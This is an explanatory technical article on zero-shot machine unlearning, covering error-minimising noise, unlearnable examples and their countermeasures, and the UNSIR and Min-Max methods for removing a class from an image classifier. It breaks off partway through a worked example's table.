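# Zero-shot unlearning with error-minimising noise in place of the forgotten data

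## What is machine unlearning, and why attempt it without the data?

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training data from a machine learning model that has already been trained. The reason is usually a deletion request, for example from someone who wants their photographs removed from a training set. Deleting the files does not change the model, because training has already used them to set its internal numbers. Training a new model without the photographs is sure to work, but for a large model this takes too much computation to repeat for every request. Unlearning methods adjust the existing model instead. Most of them need the original training data to do so, but a smaller group replaces some or all of it with synthetic inputs.

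### A classifier and its loss

Take a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten classes, among them cats, dogs and trucks, and suppose its owner has to remove the class "cat". The classifier is a neural network: layers of simple arithmetic units joined by adjustable numbers, the weights or parameters. An image goes in as pixel values and ten scores $z_1, \dots, z_{10}$ come out, one per class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

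$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{10} e^{z_j}}$$

Training needs a measure of how wrong these probabilities are. The standard one for classifiers is the cross-entropy loss, $L = -\sum_k y_k \log p_k$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other nine. The loss on a cat photograph is therefore $-\log p_{\text{cat}}$. If the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.95, the loss is about 0.05. At a probability of 0.1 it is 2.3, at 0.01 it is 4.6, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

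Gradient descent lowers this loss. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ is the direction in which a small change of the weights $\theta$ raises the loss fastest, and each training step moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. Changing the minus sign to a plus turns the rule into gradient ascent, which increases the loss.

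That gives the simplest unlearning method there is: run gradient ascent on the cat photographs until the classifier stops labelling them "cat". *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) describes this method under its usual name, NegGrad, and notes that some versions add a loss on the remaining data to limit the damage. The addition matters because the weights that recognise cats also help to recognise dogs, and because a loss with no ceiling gives ascent no natural place to stop. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Forgetting Without Access*, write the two aims as one objective, in which the new weights minimise

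$$-\lambda L(D_f; \theta) + (1-\lambda) L(D_r; \theta)$$

Here $D_f$ is the forget set, the training data whose influence should be removed (all the cat photographs), and $D_r$ is the retain set, the rest of the training data. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of forgetting relative to retaining. Computing both terms requires real data.

### Retraining as the reference

Researchers usually judge unlearning by comparison with a model retrained from scratch on the retain set alone, which Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022) call the gold model in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning*. A low score on cats does not by itself show that unlearning has worked, because a ruined classifier also scores badly on cats. Retraining is the standard because unlearning aims to produce the classifier its owner would have had if the cats had never been in the training set, and retraining produces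 exactly that. *Position* (2026), which argues that writers on language models overuse the word "unlearning", makes the comparison part of the definition. Exact unlearning has to match retraining, while approximate unlearning has to come close to it under some stated measure of distance. By that standard, a filter that only suppresses the output "cat" would not count as unlearning, however useful it might be.

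The best-known exact method, SISA, splits the training data into shards before training, so that a deletion request means retraining on only one of them. Retraining requires the shards, so SISA cannot be used when the data is gone.

Closeness to the retrained model is hard to measure because two training runs that differ only in their random seed end with different weights. Formal definitions therefore compare the distribution of models that unlearning produces with the distribution that retraining produces. Chundawat and colleagues require only similar behaviour, since models with very different weights can behave in nearly the same way. But an owner who no longer has the training set cannot build a retrained model for comparison. Researchers can, because they still have the data and only withhold it from the unlearning method, so the owner has to trust that their results carry over.

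### Whole classes and single records

In class unlearning, the forget set holds every example of one or more classes. A classifier retrained without cats has no training examples labelled "cat", so its accuracy on cats should be zero, and it has to assign each cat photograph to one of the remaining classes. Foster, Fogarty and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Machine Unlearning*, using a small network and CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes. The network retrained without one class was less certain about images of that class than the original network was, with its probabilities more spread out across the classes.

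Removing single records is a different problem. Foster and colleagues imagine a classifier trained on a million black cats and a million white dogs, and a request to remove one of the cats. A model retrained without that picture would almost certainly still call it a cat, so an unlearning method that made the model get it wrong would have moved away from the reference. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, build a general argument on this point. What such a request should remove is only the extra knowledge that came from training on the record itself. They measure that with a memorisation score, due to the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman:

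$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus \{x_i\})}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

The first term is the chance that a model $f$, trained by procedure $A$ on the full data $D$, gives example $x_i$ its dataset label. The second is the same chance when training leaves that example out. The difference is close to zero if the example is one of a million black cats, but large if it is a cat mislabelled "chair", because no model would reproduce that label without having trained on it.

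Triantafillou and colleagues would use "unlearning" only for removing a whole concept and "untraining" for removing particular examples. The two goals coincide when the forget set contains every training example of the concept, as in the cat request.

A real request may concern a class or a set of records, depending on the model. In a face-recognition system each person is a class, so one person's request is a class unlearning problem. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting*, consider requests to forget a person when the model's labels are something else, such as age groups. That person's photographs then share a label with thousands of other people's, so the model has to forget that person without forgetting the whole age group.

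### What deletion law requires

Papers on unlearning tend to open with the right to be forgotten. *Article 17 Right to erasure ('right to be forgotten')* of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) obliges a controller, the organisation responsible for the data, to erase personal data "without undue delay" where one of several grounds applies. The Irish regulator, the Data Protection Commission, lists the grounds in plain language in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*. They include withdrawn consent with no other lawful basis, data that is no longer necessary for its purpose, and unlawful processing. The duty covers only personal data, so it applies to a trained model only if the model contains some. Some papers overstate the right, including one by Chundawat and colleagues, which says it makes it necessary to delete data from models as well as from archives.

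The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which is charged with consistent application of the GDPR, concluded in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining such data through queries, is insignificant. The GDPR does not apply to running a model if doing so involves no processing of personal data.

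The French regulator, the CNIL, says in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026) that people can exercise their rights over training datasets, and over models that are not anonymous. It accepts that retraining such a model may be disproportionately expensive, and weighs that cost against the sensitivity of the data and the harm that disclosure could do. So European law may require a change to a trained model, but a deletion request does not trigger that duty automatically. The duty is more likely to apply to a face-recognition system than to a cat classifier.

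### Why the data may be missing

The most obvious reason to attempt unlearning without the data is that the owner has already deleted it. In *Fast Yet Effective Machine Unlearning*, Tarun, Chundawat and colleagues (2021) imagine a company that is asked to remove a person from its face-recognition model after it has lost access to that person's photographs. Song and colleagues argue that a company must delete the data before unlearning, because processing it again risks making new copies. They base this on Article 17 of the GDPR, but the article requires erasure "without undue delay" and doesn't specify the order of the steps, so their rule is better read as a cautious interpretation than as settled law. The CNIL's guidance gives a firmer reason to expect the data to be missing, since it does not require a controller that cannot identify the people in a training set to keep the set just to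 answer their requests.

Other reasons for not having the data are commercial. Chundawat and colleagues point out that some providers grant access to a dataset for a limited time or charge for each use, that public datasets can disappear, and that storing a full copy is expensive. Foster and colleagues add that nobody may have thought about unlearning while building the model. The person who requested the unlearning may also be unwilling to hand over the same private pictures a second time to make it possible.

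The data lost depends on the circumstances. A deletion request removes only the forget set, while an expired licence usually removes the retain set as well.

### Zero-shot and zero-glance

Tarun and colleagues introduced the term "zero-glance" for the first of those situations. The method may not use the forget set, even for unlearning, but it may use a subset of the retain set. Song and colleagues study a stricter version, "few-shot zero-glance", in which 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the training samples per class remain available.

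"Zero-shot" is used less consistently. Chundawat and colleagues, who introduced the term for unlearning, define a zero-shot method as one that needs neither the forget set nor the retain set. It receives only the trained model's parameters and the names of the classes to remove. Foster and colleagues use the term for a setting in which the method has the trained model and the forget set but not the retain set. They credit this setting to Chundawat and colleagues, although the original definition excludes both sets. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning with Proxy Adversarial Data Generation*, also allow the forget set, which zero-glance forbids. Fan and colleagues note similar confusion over "data-free" and "data-absent", and use "data-absent" to mean that the original forget set is unavailable but the retain set and one held-out picture of each person remain.

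| Term | Forget set | Retain set | Used this way by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-glance | Unavailable | A subset | Tarun and colleagues |
| Few-shot zero-glance | Unavailable | A small subset | Song and colleagues |
| Zero-shot, strict sense | Unavailable | Unavailable | Chundawat and colleagues |
| Zero-shot, looser sense | Available | Unavailable | Foster and colleagues; Chen and colleagues |
| Data-absent | Unavailable, apart from one held-out picture per person | Available | Fan and colleagues |

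The two sets do different jobs. Gradient ascent needs the cat photographs to run on, while the other nine classes are needed to preserve the rest of what the classifier has learned. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of withholding the retain set on SVHN, a set of photographed house-number digits. They first fine-tuned a classifier on the retain set together with randomly relabelled forget images. Accuracy on the unlearned class fell to 0.95 per cent, while accuracy on the others stayed at 95.97 per cent. When they withheld the retain set, accuracy on the other classes dropped by more than 15.5 per cent. For a second method, which trains the model to imitate an incompetent "teacher" on the forgotten data, the drop was about 18 percentage points when removing one class and 74 when removing three.

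A strictly zero-shot method must replace both the forget set and the retain set, and it can derive the substitutes only from the trained model.

### Federated learning

In federated learning the company that runs the model never holds the training data at all. A central server sends the current model to the participants, known as clients, which might be phones or hospitals. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns only the updated weights, and the server combines them, in the simplest scheme by taking the average over all $N$ clients:

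$$\omega^{t+1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{N} \omega_c^{t+1}$$

Here $\omega_c^{t+1}$ are the weights that client $c$ sends back in round $t$, and $\omega^{t+1}$ is the shared model for the next round. The raw data stays with the clients, which is much of the reason for using federated learning. But if a client asks for some pictures to be forgotten and the server does this by gradient ascent on the forget set, the client has to upload the pictures that federated learning had kept private.

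Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Jellyfish*, start from this point and say that conventional federated unlearning requires uploading. This is slightly too broad, since their own survey includes methods that reconstruct the model from parameter updates stored on the server, though a server that has kept no updates can't use them. In *Jellyfish*, the client replaces the pictures in the forget set with error-minimising noise, which starts as random pixels that the client optimises until the model confidently assigns them to the class the client wants removed. Chundawat and colleagues had earlier used the same kind of noise as a substitute for the classes to be kept. "Zero-shot" also has a slightly different meaning in the federated case, because the server works without the pictures but the client may still have all of them.

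## What is error-minimising noise, and how does it make data unlearnable?

Error-minimising noise was first developed to stop strangers from training models on photographs that people post online. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, proposed that the owner add a faint pattern to each photograph before uploading it. The photograph looks the same to a person, so it still works as a profile picture, but a classifier trained on it learns very little about its subject. After the upload, the owner cannot change the photographs again or control which network someone else trains on them.

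### Leaving training nothing to correct

For the cross-entropy loss, the derivative with respect to the score $z_k$ is $p_k - y_k$, the gap between the predicted probability of class $k$ and the correct value. The gradient of every weight depends on these gaps. If a classifier gives a cat photograph a "cat" probability of 0.1, the gap on the "cat" score is −0.9 and the weights change a lot. At a probability of 0.99, the gap is −0.01 and they barely change. An image whose loss is already near zero therefore contributes almost nothing to training, regardless of its content. Huang and colleagues alter an image's pixels to make its loss artificially small.

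They state this as a min-min problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label and $\delta_i$ the perturbation. The network $f_\theta$ is a source model, which the owner trains only to make the noise. The inner minimisation finds the perturbation that gives the lowest loss on the image's label, and the outer one lowers the same loss by training the source model's weights on the perturbed images.

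The bound $\epsilon$ keeps the noise invisible by limiting $\|\delta_i\|_\infty$, the largest change to any single pixel value. For CIFAR-10 the bound is 8/255, so on a scale of 0 to 255 no pixel value may change by more than 8, about 3 per cent of the range.

To solve the inner problem, Huang and colleagues repeat a small step on the pixels:

$$x'_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x'_t - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x'_t), y))\big)$$

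The gradient is taken with respect to the image, and the weights stay fixed. Taking the sign discards the gradient's size, so every pixel value moves by the same amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction lowers the loss. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ then brings any value more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to that limit. With $\alpha$ at a tenth of $\epsilon$, 20 steps are just enough to move a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other. Apart from the minus sign, this is projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard way to make adversarial examples. These are images with a small error-maximising perturbation that causes a trained classifier to misclassify them.

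The two minimisations alternate. On CIFAR-10, the owner trains the source model for 10 steps on the perturbed images, updates the noise on every image, then measures the model's error rate on the perturbed images. The loop stops when that rate drops below 1 per cent. Huang and colleagues deliberately keep each stretch of training short, presumably because a source model trained for longer would reach a low loss by recognising the objects in the images, leaving little loss for the noise to remove. The whole procedure takes about 60 per cent as long as an ordinary training run.

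### One pattern per image, or one per class

That is the sample-wise form, in which every image has its own pattern. In the class-wise form, all the images in a class share one pattern. The owner accumulates the changes from these images in a single $\delta$, taking one step per image instead of 20 so that the pattern does not fit any one image too closely. The loop stops at a 10 per cent error rate. A fifth of the training set is enough to make the patterns, and the computation needed falls to about a tenth of a training run.

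Huang and colleagues then trained new networks on CIFAR-10 with noise added to every training image, and tested them on clean images. The accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with 18 layers, fell from 94.77 to 19.93 per cent with sample-wise noise and from 94.95 to 16.42 per cent with class-wise noise, where random guessing would score 10 per cent. The noise also worked on networks other than the one that produced it. With sample-wise noise, ResNet-50 reached 18.89 per cent and the older VGG-11 reached 29.00 per cent.

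They explain the two forms differently. Class-wise noise is explicitly correlated with the label, so a network can lower its training error by learning the pattern without learning the animal. They argue that sample-wise noise has no such correlation, because every image has a different pattern. It works only because the loss is low, and training makes little use of low-loss examples.

This second explanation seemed to fit a comparison with two other kinds of noise under the same bound. Neither random nor error-maximising noise stopped the network from learning when applied sample-wise. Applied class-wise, both did, but only from about the fifteenth pass through the data, so a trainer could get around the protection by stopping early. With error-maximising noise, early stopping would have given at most 50 per cent accuracy. In both forms, error-minimising noise kept accuracy below 23 per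 cent throughout training.

The comparison depends on how long the optimiser runs. Huang and colleagues made their error-maximising noise with 20 PGD steps. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that a different team later used 250 steps and found that error-maximising noise then spoils training too. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), error-maximising noise reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 6.25 per cent, compared with 19.93 per cent for error-minimising noise. If noise made to raise the loss protects images at least as well as noise made to lower it, a low loss on the source model cannot fully explain the protection.

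### The noise as a shortcut

Yu and colleagues isolated the noise by subtracting the original photographs, gave each remaining pattern the label of its image, and fitted a linear model, which can only compute one weighted sum of the pixel values per class. The model reached 49.9 per cent training accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, 100 per cent on error-minimising noise, and over 90 per cent on every other kind of protective noise they tried. So the sample-wise patterns do correlate with the labels, strongly enough for a linear model to predict the labels from them.

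To check that linear separability makes the data unlearnable, they generated random patterns without a source model or optimisation. The only requirement was that a linear model could separate the patterns by class. A ResNet-18 trained on images with these patterns scored 13.54 per cent. Generating the patterns took less than three seconds, compared with about an hour for error-minimising noise.

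Yu and colleagues conclude that the noise creates a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails elsewhere. They give the example of a classifier that recognises cows by the grass behind them. Once a new network has learned the noise pattern, its loss is small, so the object in the picture has little effect on the weights. Liu and colleagues tested for this shortcut directly by adding noise from randomly chosen training images to clean test images. Networks trained on error-minimising noise tended to predict the class associated with the noise, whatever the photograph showed.

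However, the shortcut need not be linear. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) gives the counterexample of autoregressive noise, which a formula generates without any optimisation. A linear model fits 39.58 per cent of these noise patterns, compared with 53.88 per cent of clean images, yet a ResNet-18 trained with this noise scores only 13.77 per cent on clean images. A small two-layer convolutional network can separate the patterns, so "simple" describes the shortcut better than "linear".

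A network with low test accuracy may still have learned useful features that its final layer doesn't use. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested this by freezing networks trained on protected data and refitting only the last layer on 5,000 clean images. After training on error-maximising noise, refitting raised accuracy to 69.99 per cent, so the network had learned useful features of the photographs. With sample-wise error-minimising noise, accuracy reached only 39.56 per cent, hardly better than the 35.97 per cent from a network with random weights. Class-wise error-minimising noise gave 34.09 per cent. On this test, error-minimising noise prevents a network from learning most useful features, which some rival methods fail to do.

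### When only some of the images carry noise

A data owner normally controls only a small part of a training set. Huang and colleagues added noise to a random 80 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images, and a ResNet-18 trained on the full set still reached 86.85 per cent accuracy. Training on the clean 20 per cent alone gave 84.30 per cent, so the noisy images added only about two and a half points.

Liu and colleagues give a short derivation of why the clean images are unaffected. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the data is noisy, and write $g_u$ and $g_c$ for the average gradients on the noisy and the clean images. One step of gradient descent changes the loss on the clean images by approximately

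$$-\eta\, g_c \cdot \big[\,q\, g_u + (1-q)\, g_c\,\big]$$

If the two gradients are orthogonal, $g_c \cdot g_u$ is zero and only $-\eta(1-q)\|g_c\|^2$ remains. The noisy images then have no effect except to dilute the step. Orthogonality is an assumption, though Liu and colleagues checked it experimentally with their own type of noise.

The outcome is different when the noisy images make up a whole class. Huang and colleagues added noise to every bird image in CIFAR-10, and the trained network misclassified almost all clean bird images, while its performance on the other nine classes barely dropped. When Yu and colleagues repeated this with one randomly chosen class, accuracy was 2.4 per cent on that class and 94.6 per cent on the rest. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) also reports that accuracy on protected classes fell to nearly zero.

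The method therefore looks most useful to an individual in face recognition, where each person is a separate class. Huang and colleagues protected 50 of the 10,575 people in a face dataset, using noise made with the help of photographs of 100 people from a different dataset. The network trained on the protected dataset identified the 50 correctly 16 per cent of the time, and everyone else 86 per cent of the time. But it could still judge fairly well whether two photographs showed the same protected person. The photographs of the other 10,525 people were enough for it to learn faces in general, which noise on a few people's pictures cannot prevent.

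### Adversarial training and robust noise

Adversarial training is a standard way to make a classifier robust to adversarial examples. For each training image, the trainer finds the error-maximising perturbation within a radius $\rho_a$, then trains on the altered image. Huang and colleagues had already found that this undoes most of the protection their noise provides. With adversarial training, a classifier trained on the unlearnable version of CIFAR-10 recovered to about 85 per cent accuracy. Tripling the bound on the noise to 24/255 lowered that only to 79 per cent.

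Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, traced the failure to the loss. Error-minimising noise lowers the loss at one point, the perturbed image itself. Adversarial training works at the worst point nearby, where the loss can still be high, and so the network again has something to learn from. Their answer is robust error-minimising noise, which lowers the loss at that worst point too. It adds a third level to the problem:

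$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \; \min_{\|u_i\|_\infty \le \rho_u} \; \max_{\|a_i\|_\infty \le \rho_a} L\big(f_\theta(x_i + u_i + a_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The owner chooses the protective noise $u_i$, within a radius $\rho_u$, knowing that a trainer will respond with the worst $a_i$. The method also has to average over random crops and flips, because without that step ordinary data augmentation removed the protection. Under adversarial training with a radius of 4/255, a ResNet-18 reached 88.62 per cent accuracy when trained on images with the original noise and 48.16 per cent with the robust noise, compared with 89.51 per cent on clean images.

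Fu and colleagues also point out that if $\rho_a$ is at least as large as $\rho_u$, the trainer's perturbation can cancel the noise ($a_i = -u_i$), so the worst-case loss can never be lower than the loss on the clean image. The owner therefore needs a larger radius than the trainer uses but has to keep the noise invisible, while the trainer is free to pick a larger radius. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues raised the trainer's radius to match the noise at 8/255, and accuracy on robust unlearnable examples rose from 26.86 to 87.07 per cent. Training this way takes more computing time, and it lowered the accuracy of a network trained on clean images from 94.37 to 87.16 per cent.

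### How well the protection holds now

Later work found countermeasures that need much less computation. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) groups countermeasures into those that process the images before training, those that change the training procedure, and those that use a generative model to remove the noise. Processing the images first is often enough to defeat Huang and colleagues' noise. Liu and colleagues recovered full accuracy by converting the images to greyscale, and heavy JPEG compression recovered most of it.

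Class-wise noise has its own weakness, because every image in a class has the same pattern. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues train a linear model on the noisy images so that its weights resemble the patterns, then remove the directions of those weights from the data. The noise is also easy to detect. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) uses the fact that a linear network can fit a noisy dataset but not a clean one.

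A trainer may defeat the noise unintentionally by starting from a pretrained network, as many practitioners do. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large general photograph collection. These networks already have features for recognising objects, so the noise is no longer the easiest way to predict the label. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, a pretrained ResNet-18 scored 55.53 per cent with the noise and 55.73 without it. When Li and colleagues replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time, the protection gradually returned.

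The table shows test accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images for a ResNet-18, with and without Huang and colleagues' noise in the training set.

| Training procedure | With noise (%) | Without noise (%) | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with flips and crops | 24.82 | 91.45 | Liu and colleagues |
| Greyscale images | 89.15 | 88.84 | Liu and colleagues |
| JPEG compression at quality 10 | 80.94 | 83.90 | Liu and colleagues |
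| Linear patterns removed (class-wise noise) | 89.98 | 90.16 | Sandoval-Segura and colleagues |
| Adversarial training, radius 4/255 | 88.62 | 89.51 | Fu and colleagues |
| Starting from an ImageNet network | 61.82 | 84.10 | Li and colleagues |

Newer kinds of noise lower accuracy further in particular settings. Liu and colleagues' own noise, made with a linear source model in under a minute, limits greyscale training to 17.01 per cent accuracy. Li and colleagues' BAIT method, which ties each noise pattern to a wrong label, reduces the pretrained ResNet-18 to 14.40 per cent on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training remains the hardest to counter. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports limiting it to 74.5 per cent and calls the resulting model largely unusable, which seems overstated at that accuracy.

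The widest recent test is in *SoK*, in which Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 187 papers and tested six types of noise on three datasets. They conclude that current methods do not reliably prevent unauthorised learning. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a ResNet-18 trained with class-wise error-minimising noise still reached 47.26 per cent accuracy, against 63.42 per cent on clean images. Huang and colleagues had reported 2.70 per cent on a different set of 100 ImageNet classes, so the result evidently depends a lot on the set-up. Zhang and colleagues also used gradient descent to move the weights of networks trained on protected data a short, fixed distance, which recovered a substantial part of the lost accuracy on the CIFAR datasets.

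### From protecting images to removing a class

Zero-shot unlearning uses the same inner minimisation, which changes the pixels by gradient descent until the loss on a chosen label is close to zero. There is no outer minimisation, because the model is already trained and its weights stay fixed. The noise is not added to a photograph either, so it does not need the 8/255 bound. The optimiser starts from random pixels and can change them by any amount, producing a complete input that stands in for a class.

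Unlearning also has a different purpose. An owner protecting photographs wants training on them to leave the weights unchanged, and a low loss achieves that directly. Unlearning has to change weights that already recognise real cats. The noise may represent the class to forget, as in *Jellyfish*, or the classes to keep, as in the method of Chundawat and colleagues. In both cases, training on the noise has to affect how the model treats photographs it is not given during unlearning.

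The protection experiments don't test that. If anything, the shortcut results are a reason for caution, because they show that a pattern can determine a label without containing any features of the animal. This helps with protection but could be a serious defect in unlearning, since an update might remove the model's response to the pattern and leave its response to cats intact. Zhang and colleagues study the two fields together and run unlearning on networks trained with protective noise, but their unlearning methods use the actual training images. The 16.42 per cent that Huang and colleagues reached on CIFAR-10 is therefore not evidence that a trained classifier will forget cats after an update on noise.

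## How can noise stand in for a class the model has learned?

Unlearning methods used error-maximising noise before they used error-minimising noise. In 2021, Tarun and colleagues adapted Huang and colleagues' idea of optimising noise against a classifier's loss, but raised the loss instead of lowering it. The Min-Max method built directly on their method, UNSIR (unlearning by selective impair and repair), and introduced error-minimising noise as a substitute for missing data. UNSIR is a zero-glance method, so it still uses real photographs of the retained classes.

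### Impair and repair

To remove "cat", UNSIR first produces inputs that the classifier is as sure as possible are not cats. The optimiser starts from random pixel values and keeps the classifier's weights fixed while it minimises

$$-L(f_\theta(\tilde{x}), y) + \lambda \|\tilde{x}\|$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the noise and $y$ is the class to forget. The minus sign drives up the loss on $y$. The second term keeps the pixel values small. Otherwise, according to Tarun and colleagues, the model would learn to associate large values with the forgotten class.

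The impair step labels this noise "cat", mixes it with a sample of retained photographs, and trains the classifier on the mixture for one epoch (one pass through the data) at a high learning rate. Tarun and colleagues call the noise "anti-samples" and expect it to overwrite the weights that recognise cats. The repair step then trains for one more epoch on the retained photographs alone, to recover accuracy lost in the impair step.

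The table gives their main results. The CIFAR-10 runs used a fifth of the photographs in each retained class, or 1,000 per class. VGGFace-100 contains photographs of 100 people, each a separate class.

| Network and data | Classes forgotten | Retained accuracy, before and after (%) | Forget accuracy, before and after (%) | Retained accuracy of the retrained model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 77.86 → 71.06 | 81.01 → 0 | 78.32 |
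| AllCNN, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 82.64 → 73.90 | 91.02 → 0 | 85.90 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 20 | 77.88 → 75.38 | 82.84 → 0 | 79.73 |
| ResNet-18, VGGFace-100 | 1 | 80.63 → 72.79 | 94.00 → 3.00 | 80.42 |
| Vision transformer, VGGFace-100 | 20 | 91.52 → 85.21 | 91.30 → 26.00 | 93.70 |

On CIFAR-10 the whole procedure took less than four seconds for ResNet-18. Gradient ascent on the real forget set did worse, leaving AllCNN (a small, purely convolutional network) with 42.39 per cent accuracy on the retained classes and 13.47 per cent on the forgotten one. The comparison is a little unfair because gradient ascent was run without retained photographs, which could have limited the loss of accuracy.

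Those photographs also seem to cause much of the forgetting. When Tarun and colleagues cut the learning rate of the impair step to 0.001, ResNet-18 still recognised 72.06 per cent of the forgotten class after that step. The repair step, which uses no noise, then reduced this to 0.80 per cent. Fine-tuning on retained data alone, with no noise at any stage, reduced accuracy on the class to 24.55 per cent. The cross-entropy gradient explains this. On a photograph of a dog, the correct value for "cat" is zero, so each training step lowers the "cat" score slightly, and the data contains no cats to raise it again. UNSIR's results are therefore weak evidence of what noise could achieve alone.

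### The Min-Max method, line by line

In January 2022, about two months later, Chundawat and colleagues, the same four researchers, removed the real photographs as well. Their Min-Max method runs as follows:

1. Start an empty dataset.
2. For each class $i$ to forget, draw a batch of 256 random inputs from a normal distribution.
3. For 400 steps, compute $-L(f_\theta(\tilde{x}), i) + \lambda\|\tilde{x}\|^2$ and move the pixels down its gradient. This is UNSIR's error-maximising noise.
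4. Add the finished noise to the dataset under the label $i$.
5. For each class $i$ to keep, draw another random batch and take 400 steps down the gradient of $L(f_\theta(\tilde{x}), i)$, with no penalty on pixel size. This gives error-minimising noise.
6. Add that noise under its own label too.
7. Shuffle the dataset and divide it into batches.
8. For each batch, compute the ordinary cross-entropy loss against the stored labels and update the weights by ordinary gradient descent.

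The method trains on every input with ordinary gradient descent, never gradient ascent, so any forgetting has to come from the contents of the noise. Training takes only two "impair steps" at a learning rate of 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and three at 0.001 on SVHN. The method omits the repair step because Chundawat and colleagues found that it did not improve retained accuracy without real data.

The method used error-minimising noise because real photographs of a retained class have a very low loss, which makes minimising the loss a natural way to synthesise such images. But many inputs with a low loss look nothing like the photographs, and the results for forgetting one class were poor.

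| Network | Data | Retained accuracy, before and after (%) | Forget accuracy, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllCNN | CIFAR-10 | 84.05 → 20.48 | 87.49 → 5.11 |
| AllCNN | SVHN | 94.52 → 72.92 | 95.16 → 42.32 |
| AllCNN | MNIST | 97.84 → 10.57 | 99.61 → 0 |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 59.80 → 55.32 | 65.25 → 23.98 |
| LeNet | SVHN | 85.69 → 81.80 | 81.42 → 89.73 |
| LeNet | MNIST | 98.15 → 96.96 | 99.59 → 99.37 |
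| ResNet9 | CIFAR-10 | 84.83 → 10.85 | 88.50 → 0 |
| ResNet9 | SVHN | 82.76 → 53.75 | 87.11 → 49.65 |
| ResNet9 | MNIST | 98.57 → 12.32 | 99.10 → 0 |

MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and LeNet is a small, old network designed to read them. In all three runs where forget accuracy reached zero, retained accuracy fell to between 10 and 13 per cent, about what guessing among nine classes would give. In the runs where the model could still recognise the retained classes, it also kept much or all of its accuracy on the forgotten one, and LeNet became better at recognising the forgotten SVHN digit. The closest to a success was LeNet on CIFAR-10, which lost four and a half points of accuracy on the retained classes but still recognised about a quarter of the images in the forgotten class.

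Chundawat and colleagues blamed the quality of the noise and presented Min-Max as a baseline for their second method, gated knowledge transfer, which trains a new network instead. Min-Max, which later papers such as Wang and colleagues' call EMMN, is now mainly of historical interest. Chen and colleagues count Chundawat and colleagues' work among the zero-shot attempts that reduce accuracy on the retained data too much.

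### What one training step on noise does to a photograph

"Quality" can be made more precise. An update on noise can change the network's output for a photograph only through what the noise and the photograph have in common inside the network. For the last layer, a short calculation shows how large that change is. The calculation is not from the UNSIR or Min-Max papers, and the numbers in the example are invented.

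The earlier layers turn an input $x$ into a list of features $h(x)$. The last layer has a weight vector $w_k$ for each class and computes the score $z_k = w_k \cdot h(x)$ (leaving out the constant that most networks add). For noise $\tilde{x}$ with label $y$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $w_k$ is $(p_k(\tilde{x}) - y_k)\,h(\tilde{x})$. One step of gradient descent on the last layer therefore changes the score of a real photograph $x$ by

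$$\Delta z_k(x) = -\eta\,\big(p_k(\tilde{x}) - y_k\big)\; h(\tilde{x}) \cdot h(x)$$

The dot product at the end is the overlap, which is the sum over all features of the feature's value on the noise times its value on the photograph. If the overlap is zero, the update does not change the photograph's scores, however much it changes the response to the noise. Gradient ascent gives the same formula with a plus sign in front.

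Suppose a classifier has three classes, cat, dog and truck, and gives some error-minimising noise for "cat" the probabilities (0.90, 0.06, 0.04). The step size is 0.1 and the noise's overlap with a real cat photograph is 10, so their product is 1. To unlearn "cat", we could use gradient ascent on the noise with the label "cat", or relabel the noise "dog" and train normally. The last column assumes that the photograph starts with the same probabilities as the noise.

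| Update on the noise | Overlap | Change in "cat" score | Change in "dog" score | Change in "truck" score | Probability of "cat" on the photograph afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on "cat" | 10 | −0.10 | +0.06 | +0.04 | 0.885 |
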